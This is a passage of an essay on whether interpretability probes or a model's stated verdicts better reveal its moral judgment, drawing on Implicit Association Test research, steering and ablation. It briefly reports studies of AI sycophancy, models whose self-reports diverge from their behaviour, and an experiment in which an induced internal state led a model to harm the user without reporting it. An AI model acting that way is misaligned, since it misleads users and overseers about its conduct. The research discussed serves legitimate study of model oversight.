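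A probe trained on "wrong" and "acceptable" acts might pick up that general evaluation. It could score Maya's lie as bad because lying to a friend is imprudent, or because a dull novel and a year of wasted effort are sad. To support the label "morally wrong", the probe's builder would have to show that the score stays low for acts that are foolish, rude or unlucky but not immoral. The study examined heads and features rather than probes of this kind, so it gives a reason to run the test but does not predict the result.

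### Knowing what people call wrong

A probe that passed all these tests could still be measuring the model's knowledge of what people condemn rather than the model's own judgment, which parallels the cultural reading of the IAT. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people praise and condemn each other. A model can therefore represent that most people would call an act wrong without judging it wrong itself, just as someone with a peanut allergy knows that peanuts are popular. The usual training method makes the two hard to separate because it fits the probe to predict human verdicts from the hidden states, without using the model's own verdict.

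Nosek and Hansen separated attitudes from cultural knowledge by asking about both. A researcher can likewise ask a model whether an act is wrong and whether most people would call it wrong, then look for cases where the answers differ. If the probe's score in those cases matches the answer about most people, "perceived disapproval" would be a better name for it than "judgment". This test would work best on topics where the model has little reason to misstate its own verdict. On a sensitive topic, a mismatch between the probe and that verdict could mean either that the probe measures cultural knowledge or that the verdict is insincere.

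Stories about invented communities can also test whether a probe tracks reported opinion. One story could say that everyone in a village condemns whistling after dark, and another that nobody there minds a custom that leaves children injured. A probe that tracks reported opinion would score the whistling as "wrong" and the custom as "acceptable". The custom is the more informative case, because a model might reasonably judge that whistling is disrespectful where everyone objects to it.

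What makes a judgment one's own may be less clear for a model than for a person. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites a strict account of validity, under which a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model's own assessment of wrongness should presumably also help produce its answers and choices. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that what it detects has this effect.

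Stated verdicts have to meet the same standard. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences GPT models expressed, so those answers were partly measuring a reaction to the labels. Evidence that a probe reads cultural knowledge would weaken the case for overruling the model's verdict of "acceptable" on Maya's lie, but it would not show that this verdict was the model's considered judgment.

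## Which measure better predicts behaviour?

A score that predicts behaviour can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. If IAT scores were better than questionnaires at predicting which managers would turn down Black applicants, an employer would have a reason to take the scores seriously, whether they reflected an attitude, cultural knowledge or something else. Three meta-analyses combine the results of hundreds of studies on whether the IAT predicts behaviour.

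### Three meta-analyses

Greenwald and colleagues published the earliest of the three in 2009, covering 122 research reports and 14,900 people. Its topics included consumer choices, political preferences and drug use as well as prejudice. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions, which accounts for about 7.5% of the variance. The average for self-reports was 0.361, or about 13% of the variance, but it varied much more from study to study.

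Self-reports predicted behaviour less well when the topic was socially sensitive. In 32 samples that measured behaviour involving Black and white people, the IAT predicted that behaviour significantly better than self-reports did, which supported the case for implicit measures.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues questioned that result in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013). In the earlier meta-analysis, self-reports correlated with behaviour towards racial and other groups at only about 0.12. Two other meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 between self-reported prejudice and behaviour. If the questionnaires in the IAT studies had predicted behaviour that well, the IAT would not have outperformed them on any topic. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours in these studies may have been so varied that no questionnaire could have predicted them better.

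Their own meta-analysis covered only race and ethnicity. They kept each correlation separate where the earlier one had averaged all the behaviours in a sample, and they corrected errors in the earlier data, including a result from a fabricated study. Across 86 samples, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for self-reports. The IAT was slightly ahead for race (0.15 against 0.10) and slightly behind for ethnicity (0.12 against 0.15). The IAT's results also differed by type of outcome:

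| What the studies measured | Average correlation with the IAT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour towards another person, such as choosing a partner for a task | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Judgments of people, such as ratings of academic ability | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| Preferences for policies and candidates | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Subtle behaviour, such as posture and shows of emotion | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
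| Response times on other tasks | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Brain activity | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.73 |

The IAT predicted brain activity best, the outcome least like discrimination. For subtle behaviour, such as posture and facial expression, the interval includes zero. This fits poorly with a popular theory that implicit attitudes mainly guide what people do without deliberation, which implies that the IAT should predict such behaviour best.

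Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) analysed a much larger set of studies, from 217 research reports with more than 36,000 people, all on behaviour towards social groups. The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was 0.10, which means the measures accounted for 1% of the variance in behaviour. Results varied so much that the correlation in a new study in this area could be expected to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32.

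They also tested the theory about deliberation directly, by rating how easily people could control each behaviour. Controllability made no difference to how well implicit measures predicted behaviour, but the expected correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from 0.01 for the least controllable behaviours to 0.16 for the most controllable. Implicit measures may therefore predict better than questionnaires when people can't easily control their behaviour, but only because questionnaires predict worse in those cases.

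Most of the studies were far too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.10, which takes 782 people. The median sample was 40, so a single study of ordinary size provides almost no evidence about whether the IAT predicts behaviour.

### When the IAT predicts better

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.37, in 13 studies. People sometimes cite this figure as the IAT's accuracy when the test closely matches the behaviour, but a close match was only one of five conditions that the studies had to meet. They also had to make the link between implicit attitudes and behaviour their main focus, use a standard IAT or one particular alternative, use attributes that are true opposites, and compare how people treated two groups. The average fell as the conditions were relaxed:

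| Studies included | Average correlation | People needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Those that met all five conditions | 0.37 | 54 |
| Also those without opposite attributes or a comparison of two groups | 0.23 | 145 |
| Also those with a looser match or another type of test | 0.13 | 461 |
| All studies | 0.10 | 782 |

The figure of 0.37 may be optimistic. Most of the conditions came from patterns in the same data, so some may reflect chance. Researchers may also have made the link with behaviour their main focus after finding that it was strong. The evidence that a close match matters is especially weak. A close match went with higher correlations when the coders knew each study's results, but not significantly when a coder was blind to them. For self-reports, however, the advantage of a close match held up under blind coding.

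The best type of implicit test is also uncertain. In this meta-analysis, the standard IAT predicted better than its variants (0.10 against 0.06). *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four tests using data from more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The single-category IAT, which asks about one group instead of two, was clearly the best predictor.

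Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski (2018) argue in *Understanding Implicit Bias* that critics expect too much of a general attitude measure. Someone who likes hot dogs will usually not eat one at 7:30 in the morning, or while trying to impress someone who loves escargot. Liking hot dogs therefore correlates only weakly with eating them overall, but it is still relevant. They add that familiar measures in other fields do little better. For example, SAT scores correlate with first-year college grades at 0.24, and IQ correlates with income at 0.2 to 0.3.

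Meissner and colleagues suggest further reasons for the weak results. The IAT measures whether people like something, but behaviour may depend more on whether they want it at that moment. An association can also be too vague to favour any particular act.

These are good reasons not to expect a correlation of 0.8, but they apply to questionnaires too, so they aren't a reason to favour the IAT. Brownstein and colleagues also expect implicit measures to do better when people lack the motivation or opportunity to deliberate. A meta-analysis of priming studies supported this, but Kurdi and Seitchik's results on controllability did not support it for the IAT.

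### The adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on the analysis. The participants were 2,114 white Americans. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, two of the critics who wrote the 2013 meta-analysis, and Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the favourable 2009 meta-analysis.

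Axt and colleagues gave participants four implicit measures (a standard race IAT, a single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure), four self-reports, and four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination, such as deciding whether to trust a partner with money. They used latent variables to represent what each set of four had in common, which removes much of the random error in the individual tests. They also repeated the analysis under many defensible analytic choices to see whether the result depended on any of them.

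Self-reports predicted discrimination much better than the implicit measures did, explaining about 45% of its variance. The implicit measures correlated modestly with discrimination and explained about 2.5% of the variance beyond what the self-reports explained, which is within the 1% to 5% range that Meissner and colleagues drew from the three meta-analyses.

The 45% refers to the tendency that the four tasks share, not to what a person does on any one of them. The tasks had weak internal reliability, so a single task is a poor guide to that tendency. Suppose scores on one task correlate with it at 0.3. Attitudes that explain 45% of the tendency correlate with it at √0.45, or about 0.67, so their correlation with the task would be about

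0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20

which is 4% of the variance. Raw implicit scores did worse still. The race IAT's correlations with the four tasks were 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, according to Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a critical post by Schimmack.

The study found some evidence that implicit measures predicted behaviour better, and added more to the predictions from self-reports, among participants with weaker executive function (which includes impulse control) and among those with little motivation to control prejudice. Both findings fit the theory that implicit attitudes guide people who can't or don't correct for them. But people with little motivation to control prejudice also have less reason to edit their answers, so the implicit test did not help most where the original argument said a questionnaire would fail.

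Axt and colleagues say their results allow both an optimistic and a pessimistic interpretation. Optimists can point to the small contribution of implicit measures in a large study that sceptics helped design, while pessimists can note that a questionnaire, which is easier to give, predicted far more. Both sides agree that the next step is to study organizations in which people have to answer for their decisions.

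### Can two measures of one attitude both add something?

The 2.5% would be interesting if it came from an attitude that self-reports miss. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, shows that an increment can appear without one. Feraco simulated 1,000 people who each have a single racial attitude, L, and generated three scores for each person:

behaviour = 0.33 × L + noise

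questionnaire = 0.80 × L + noise

implicit test = 0.50 × L + noise

The noise is random and separate for each score. The three scores share only L, so the implicit test contains no information about behaviour except through the attitude that the questionnaire also measures. Yet when Feraco predicted behaviour from both measures at once, the coefficients were 0.19 for the questionnaire and 0.10 for the implicit test. Both were statistically significant, so each test appeared to contribute something of its own.

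This happens because the questionnaire measures L imperfectly. Two people with the same questionnaire score can differ in L, and the one with the higher implicit score probably has the higher L. The implicit test therefore corrects some of the questionnaire's error.

The formula for the implicit test's coefficient shows the same thing. When all scores are on a standard scale, it is

(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

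where r₁ is the correlation of the implicit test with behaviour, r₂ that of the questionnaire with behaviour, and r₃ that of the two tests with each other. Feraco's settings give expected correlations of 0.140, 0.196 and 0.279, so the coefficient should be about

(0.140 − 0.196 × 0.279) / (1 − 0.279²) ≈ 0.09

which is close to the simulated 0.10. If the questionnaire measured L without error, r₂ would rise to 0.313 and r₃ to 0.447. The top line would then be 0.140 − 0.313 × 0.447, which is zero, and the implicit test would add nothing.

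Axt and colleagues reduced random error by using latent variables, so this simple version of the problem does not fully apply to their study. But latent variables don't remove error that all four questionnaires share, such as error caused by a general wish to seem fair. If there is such an error, an implicit measure could still improve the prediction merely by helping to correct it.

Feraco therefore reanalysed the data from the 2025 preprint, adding a latent variable for a general racial attitude that influences both implicit and explicit attitudes. In this model, the part specific to self-reports still predicted discrimination strongly (a coefficient of about 0.60), while the part specific to implicit measures did not predict it significantly (about 0.09).

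That result is weaker than the simulation. The model has to estimate five paths from only three correlations, those among the latent variables for implicit attitudes, explicit attitudes and behaviour. Two paths run from the general attitude to the implicit and explicit ones, and one runs from each of the three attitudes to behaviour. Unless further assumptions fix some of the paths, many sets of values fit the data equally well, and in some of them the implicit part predicts discrimination. Feraco's printed code includes no such assumptions, so the model can't establish that the true increment is zero. The simulation still shows that a positive increment doesn't prove there is a second attitude.

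In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, another post on Replication Index, Schimmack objects to the implicit latent variable. Evaluative priming loaded only about 0.08 on it and the affect misattribution procedure 0.25, so the variable mostly reflected the two versions of the IAT. The published model assumes that the two versions share only the attitude. If they also share a method, as Schimmack had argued about earlier data, some of what is labelled implicit attitude in the model is skill at the IAT's sorting task.

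The estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes depends heavily on the choice of assumption. It was 0.41 in the published model, but about 0.74, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.92, when Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. This interval excludes a perfect correlation, so the two attitudes may still differ somewhat. The raw correlations favour equal validity, because the affect misattribution procedure predicted the four tasks at least as well as the IAT did, with correlations of 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12.

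The dispute is about whether the small increment comes from a distinct implicit attitude. Neither reanalysis challenges the finding that self-reports predicted discrimination much better. That finding may need qualifying, though. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues note that self-reports and behavioural tasks often have similar procedures, which can raise the correlation between them. For example, a questionnaire and a laboratory game both give people time to decide how they want to come across.

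### Do small effects add up?

Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek argued in 2015 that small correlations can matter, because a small effect can cause a great deal of discrimination if it applies to many people, or to the same person many times.

Small biases can add up to large effects. Suppose a company has five rounds of promotion, and bias lowers a Black employee's chance of passing each round from 50% to 48%. That difference is hard to notice in any one round, but it makes Black employees about 18% less likely to pass all five (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82). Similarly, if bias lowered applicants' chance of being hired by one percentage point in each of 100,000 decisions, about 1,000 people would miss out on a job.

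A correlation does not show how large the effect on each decision is. Suppose managers' IAT scores correlate at 0.10 with the gap between the salaries they offer to white and Black applicants. If the standard deviation of that gap across managers is $200, managers who score one standard deviation higher have a gap that is $20 larger on average. With the same correlation but a standard deviation of $5,000, the difference is $500. Oswald and colleagues make a similar complaint in their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*.

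Schimmack also argues on Replication Index that the defence treats a correlation as a cause. The effects can add up only if the attitude behind the score changes what people do. For example, if IAT scores and salary gaps both happened to be higher in the same regions, reducing managers' implicit bias might not change any salaries.

Even if the defence succeeds, it applies to totals and is little help in predicting what an individual will do. When two scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.10, a person who is above average on one has a 53% chance of being above average on the other. At a correlation of 0.37, the chance is 62%. A public health official can use a predictor like that to estimate what will happen in a large population, but a judge could not reasonably use it to decide whether one manager discriminated.

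The same distinction applies to a chatbot with millions of users. A slight tendency to approve of lies could affect many conversations, so a developer might want to detect it even with a probe whose scores are only weakly related to behaviour. But that weak relation would not justify overruling the model's verdict on Maya's lie.

### Why accuracy on moral labels is not enough

A model's behaviour includes the advice it gives, the choices it makes as an agent, and what it says to users when it could lie to them. Researchers usually test moral probes on something other than behaviour. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, for instance, a probe predicts how much each step of a model's written reasoning draws on five ethical frameworks. The score measures how closely the probe's predictions match the framework labels. A good score shows that the hidden states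 contain information about the reasoning, but it doesn't show what the model would do.

Suppose a model has 100 chances to tell a lie, and people label 50 of the lies as wrong and 50 as acceptable. A probe gives the same label as people in every case, so its accuracy is 100%. The model then tells 30 of the wrong lies and 30 of the acceptable ones. The probe's labels don't help predict which lies the model will tell, because the model is equally likely to tell either kind.

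Martorell and Bianchi mention a related finding by other researchers that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. A moral probe might likewise register that Maya did something questionable without indicating what the model would tell its own user about a dull novel.

Asking a model about its decision does not solve the problem either. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats a model's answer to "Do you report?" as a behavioural intention. An intention is closer to behaviour than a moral verdict is, but it is still something the model states about itself.

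### Do models do what they say?

Several recent studies compare models' self-reports with their choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) gave 24 models a word association test for altruism, a questionnaire, and a series of choices in which one option was altruistic. The models rated themselves at 5.65 out of 7 on average, or 77.5% of the way up the scale, and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Across models, self-ratings and choices correlated at 0.36. This is close to the average for people in the 2009 meta-analysis, but with only 24 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.67.

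The word association test had a different problem. Every model linked altruism with positive words, and 42% scored above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. With so many scores near the maximum, the test can't do much to predict which models will behave better.

Two other studies matched the self-report questions more closely to the behaviour being measured, and still found a gap between self-reports and behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, and people checked that each scenario matched its statement. Models' agreement with the statements still poorly predicted what they did in the scenarios.

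*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether the use of human personality terms explains the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Its 300 items instead describe chatbot behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with users or refusing harmless requests, and 25 models answered every item 30 times. Self-reports matched behaviour on only one dimension, verbosity. Repeating each item reduces random error, so noisy answers probably don't explain the gap. The study also warns that when other language models rate the behaviour, their ratings can agree with the self-reports but differ from people's judgements.

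*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to self-reports. Models' answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, when the questions were detailed and were asked in the same session as the behaviour. Answers to questions about the "Big Five" personality traits, which are standard in research on people, predicted behaviour far worse.

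A shared session can inflate such a result, as may have happened when Bai and colleagues paired word associations and decisions within single prompts. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* therefore repeated the comparison with the questions and the behaviour in separate sessions. The link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but hardly changed for a task on honesty and one based on the IAT. Some self-reports therefore predict behaviour in a new conversation, but researchers have to check which ones.

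The sycophancy result is relevant to Maya's lie because praising a dull novel tells its author what he wants to hear. A model's statement that it would give honest feedback may be weak evidence of what it will tell a hopeful novelist.

### Would a probe do better?

Models' self-reports are weak, which leaves room for a probe to improve on them but doesn't show that it would. One experiment suggests that hidden states can affect choices in ways that models do not report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a direction associated with pain to a model's hidden states, then let the model press a button that supposedly relieved the pain. Without the added direction, the model never pressed the button when doing so would harm the user. With it, the model did so in 373 trials. The model did not name pain in its reports in any of the 1,212 trials with the added direction.

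A questionnaire about pain would therefore have missed a state that accompanied a serious change in behaviour. But the researchers induced that state themselves, and did not use a probe to predict the model's choices under normal conditions. The button's name may also be misleading, because later work on the original version of the task found that models' choices do not track relief.

None of these studies compares how well a probe and a model's stated answers predict what that model later does. A brief search for such a comparison from 2025 or 2026 found none, but it could have missed one. For now, there is no direct evidence that a moral probe predicts a model's conduct better than its stated verdicts do.

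The test suggested earlier would be easy to run on an open model. It predicts the model's own kind lies first from its verdicts alone, then from its verdicts and the probe's scores together. A researcher could write 500 situations in which the model can tell a kind lie and record whether it does. In separate sessions, the researcher would show the model a description of each lie, ask whether it is acceptable, and record the verdict, the logit margin and the probe score.

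Feraco's simulation shows why a simple comparison could mislead. Suppose the model has a single assessment of each lie, and both the verdict and the probe reflect it imperfectly. Adding the probe would then improve the prediction even if it contained nothing that the model's answers lack. A second verdict, from a reworded question, would help in the same way. The results might look like this:

| Predictors | Variance in lying explained |
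|---|---|
| One stated verdict | 10% |
| One stated verdict and the probe | 15% |
| Average margin over ten wordings | 16% |
| Average margin over ten wordings and the probe | 16.5% |

In these invented figures, the probe improves prediction by five percentage points when added to a single verdict, but by only half a point when added to a careful measurement of what the model says. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing it with a noisy answer. If the probe still added five points in the last row, the hidden states would contain information about the model's behaviour that its answers to these questions did not.

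The researcher would also have to train the probe on moral labels rather than on the model's lies. A probe trained on the lies might predict them very well by detecting, for instance, that the user sounds fragile. It would be useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but its score would not be a moral assessment and could not show that the model "really" considers Maya's lie wrong.

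## Does changing what is read change behaviour?

A measure can predict behaviour well without measuring anything that causes it. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but holding the needle up won't stop the storm. To learn whether an attitude causes behaviour, researchers have to change the attitude and see whether behaviour follows. They also have to check that they changed the attitude itself, because a procedure that alters only the test score can't show whether the attitude affects behaviour.

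### Experiments that change implicit scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Each study randomly assigned people to different procedures and gave them an implicit test of an association they probably already had. Some procedures countered the association, for instance by showing pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people. Others gave participants the goal of responding without bias, threatened them with a speech in front of judges, or kept their minds busy by having them remember a long number.

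The scores changed, but only a little. Countering an association lowered bias by 0.23 standard deviations, and setting a goal of showing less bias lowered it by 0.29. After a drop of 0.23, a person who started at the average would score below about 59% of people who had no treatment. Threats, affirmations and changes of mood had no clear effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true changes may be smaller.

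Directly countering an association changed behaviour even less, reducing biased behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.20. Threats, by contrast, changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but implicit scores by only 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Forscher and colleagues also used mediation analysis to test whether procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores. This analysis multiplies the procedure's effect on the score by the score's relation to behaviour among people who had the same procedure. In the 63 samples with enough data, the product did not differ significantly from zero for any type of procedure.

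The small change in behaviour is weaker evidence than the mediation result. Implicit scores in these studies correlated with behaviour at only 0.09. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, lowering the score by 0.23 standard deviations would be expected to change behaviour by only

0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

standard deviations. If the test had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for error would raise this to about 0.04. We should therefore expect almost no change in behaviour whether implicit attitudes are a weak cause of it or no cause at all.

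Forscher and colleagues point out several limits of the evidence. About 82% of the samples were entirely students, only 3% used procedures lasting more than one session, and fewer than 7% measured anything after the first session. In a separate series of experiments in 2016, nine procedures that immediately lowered implicit scores had little or no effect days later. The measures of behaviour were often poor, too. Many recorded a single act, such as how close someone sat to a Black person, and some only asked what people intended to do.

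Some procedures, such as telling participants to fake their responses, may also have changed the score without changing the attitude. If behaviour stays the same in those cases, the result doesn't show whether the attitude affects behaviour.

Forscher and colleagues also consider the possibility that associations are a "scar" left by ideas that often occur together in society, with little causal force of their own. Scores could then still predict how common some behaviour is in a population, but lowering them would not change the behaviour. They call this account incomplete, partly because it doesn't explain why implicit scores predict behaviour better for some people than for others. Experiments on new attitudes also fit it poorly. In a 2012 experiment, researchers randomly attributed unfamiliar policies to Democrats or Republicans, and a mediation analysis suggested that this affected people's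 stated attitudes through their implicit ones. But the experiment measured only what people said about the policies, and there is still little experimental evidence that implicit attitudes cause behaviour.

### Removing what the probe reads

To weaken an association in a person's memory, psychologists have to use pictures, instructions or threats, which may also affect many other things. With an open model, a researcher can directly change the numbers that a probe reads, keep the question and the model's weights the same, and let the model compute a new answer.

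Changing what is read lets researchers test a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws between information a system represents and information its later computations use. In human vision, for instance, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

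One test is to remove the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced one such test, amnesic probing, in 2021. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a probe to find the directions that carried a feature, removed those directions from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

The earlier two-number example shows how removal works. The probe's weights are (2, −1), Maya's lie has the hidden state (2.5, 1), and its score is 1.5. To erase what the probe reads, a researcher can move every hidden state along the probe's direction until its score is zero:

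new h = h − (s / |w|²) × w

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, 4 + 1 = 5. For Maya's lie, the researcher subtracts 0.3 × (2, −1), leaving (1.9, 1.3). For the returned wallet, which scored −2, the same formula gives (1.8, 1.1). The probe now scores both stories at zero, so its scores no longer distinguish them. The model then finishes its computation from the altered states, and the researcher checks whether its verdicts or logit margins have changed.

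Any change to a hidden state can disturb a model, so the researcher also has to remove random directions for comparison. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) made this comparison with a model that solves puzzles. Probes could read many facts about a Sudoku or a maze from the model's internal states, but removing the probes' directions affected the model's behaviour about as little as removing random ones. Replacing whole states had a much larger effect.

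*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in a language model's true-or-false answers under a deceptive prompt. The study broke the hidden states down into features and ranked them by how much they mattered to the probe and, separately, by how much they affected the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score further but changed the answers much less. A large change in a probe's reading is therefore a poor sign that the model's answer will change.

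If removal has no effect on the answer, the information may still be present elsewhere. In the two-number example, the second probe, with weights (1, 1) and a constant of −4, still separates the altered stories slightly, scoring Maya's lie at −0.8 and the wallet at −1.1. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removal at layer 24 left a true-or-false distinction decodable at 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Unchanged answers could not have shown that the model ignored the distinction, because so much of it remained. A researcher who finds no effect should train a new probe on the altered states and confirm that it fails.

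A change in the answer can also be misleading, because a direction may carry several kinds of information at once. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied a pattern of errors in medical answers. Erasing the pattern from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because its direction overlapped heavily with information the model needed for the task. Pushing the states along a fixed direction failed to correct the errors. But a probe for the pattern still helped identify answers that were likely to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.610, which is modest but higher than that of five other uncertainty measures.

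### Pushing what the probe reads

The other test, steering, adds a direction to the hidden state:

new h = h + α × v

In this formula, v is the direction and α sets how strongly it is added. Adding half of the probe's weights to the vector for Maya's lie gives (2.5, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (3.5, 0.5), and the probe's score rises from 1.5 to 4. Adding any probe's weights in this way would raise its score, so the test is whether the model's margin of 1.2 in favour of "acceptable" falls.

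Martorell and Bianchi compared models' ratings of their own states with probe scores, and used steering to check that the two were causally connected. They pushed each model's activations up or down along the probe for the state it was rating, without changing the conversation. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. On a scale from 0 to 9, ratings averaged 0.9 to 2.1 points higher with the upward push than with the downward one, depending on the state.

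In the two smallest Llama models, they also tried 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in four of eight cases. If the probes' directions were no better than random ones, we would expect this in fewer than one of the eight cases, so some of the probes do more than disturb the model. In the other four cases, at least one random direction had as large an effect as the probe's.

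These results show that the directions can influence ratings, but not that each direction influences only its own rating. Martorell and Bianchi did not report whether pushing along the wellbeing probe also changed interest ratings. It may have, since they found that most ratings correlated more strongly with another state's probe than with their own.

A failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between average hidden states, while the best detectors also adjusted for how the numbers in those states vary together.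 Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found cases in which a direction steered a model towards the right answer even though converting its middle-layer states directly into word scores did not reveal that answer.

### Steering moral verdicts

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) applied steering to moral verdicts in small open models. Each act in the dataset has two versions of the question, one that cites a social rule and one that mentions the outcomes for those involved. Shi trained one probe to tell the two kinds of question apart and another to tell permissible acts from prohibited ones, then added each probe's direction to the hidden state of the last token before the answer.

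The direction for permissible and prohibited acts is the closer counterpart to a probe for wrongness. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding it when the model answered questions about permissible acts roughly tripled the odds of "acceptable" if the question cited a rule (log odds +1.11), but cut them by about a third if the question mentioned outcomes (log odds −0.41). If the direction simply represented "acceptable", it should have shifted the odds the same way in both cases.

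The direction for the kind of question had larger effects. At a moderate strength, it moved the log odds by an average of 1.7 one way or the other. Two random directions moved them by 0.78 and 0.64, between a third and a half as much. The probe was right on only 59% of newly worded questions, while a simple keyword search was right on 75%. Shi therefore describes the result as sensitivity to how a moral question is framed and doesn't claim that the model has adopted a style of moral reasoning.

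Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a stricter comparison than random directions. They built one steering direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They computed each direction from the change in a model's hidden states when an instruction to apply that framework replaced a neutral one. Another language model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework.

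Prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's in all three models tested. Steering moved both scores in the same way. Even at the highest steering strength in the main experiment, the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian directions differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and the two directions sometimes produced identical answers. Xu and Sun's method could separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so a general inability to detect differences does not explain this result.

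The Kantian and utilitarian directions were almost the same because both mostly represented a request to apply some ethical framework. Suppose the Kantian direction is (1, 0.25) and the utilitarian one is (1, −0.25). They differ only in the second number, which accounts for 0.0625 of each direction's squared length of 1.0625, or about 6%. In the real models, the part that differed accounted for 5% to 8%. If a researcher had tested only the Kantian direction against random ones, any effect would have looked like evidence of Kantian reasoning.

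A direction for wrongness could have the same problem. In a study of 14 models, Liga and colleagues found a direction for evaluating things as better or worse that was needed for moral verdicts and enough to shift them. But it also shifted verdicts about prudence, manners and taste. To show that a direction acts through moral wrongness, a researcher would have to compare it with directions built in the same way for foolishness, rudeness and bad luck.

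### Why steering doesn't show ordinary use

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answer, but the model may still hardly rely on that direction in ordinary use. Similarly, a driver can stop a car with the handbrake, but this doesn't show that she normally stops it that way.

The size of the push can create this difference. Suppose each unit along a probe's direction lowers the margin for "acceptable" by 0.4. Across ordinary stories, the hidden states have a standard deviation of only 0.2 along that direction, so this variation moves the margin by about 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the margins have an overall standard deviation of 1.6, the direction accounts for (0.08/1.6)², or about 0.25%, of their variance. But a push of five units would lower the margin for Maya's lie by 2.0, from 1.2 to −0.8, and the model would answer "wrong".

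A researcher can reduce this problem by using pushes no larger than the differences between real stories. For example, subtracting 0.7 × (2, −1) from Maya's hidden state gives (1.1, 1.7), which has the same probe score as the returned wallet. If a change of that size doesn't alter the verdict but a much larger one does, the successful steering gives little evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer.

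A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, describes steering as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to change behaviour and removal as a test of whether it is necessary. The results of these tests may also change as a model learns. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable during training before they causally influence the output, so a probe could detect a moral distinction that the model does not yet use.

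Removal is especially useful when a probe and a stated verdict disagree. In the case of Maya's lie, the information the probe detects did not decide the answer. The model may still have used it but given more weight to something else, such as the friend's feelings. If so, removing the information should raise the margin for "acceptable" above 1.2, even though the printed answer stays the same. If the margin stays near 1.2 and a new probe confirms that the removal worked, the model probably did not use the information for this verdict.

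## When two sound measures disagree, which one gives the real view?

Suppose the probe and the stated verdict have both passed every test so far. Each gives the same result when a researcher rebuilds it, each responds to wrongness and not to sadness or deceit, and the model uses the information that the probe detects. The probe still returns "wrong" for Maya's lie, and the model answers "acceptable". More tests of the same kind won't show which one gives the model's real view, because that now depends on what counts as having a view.

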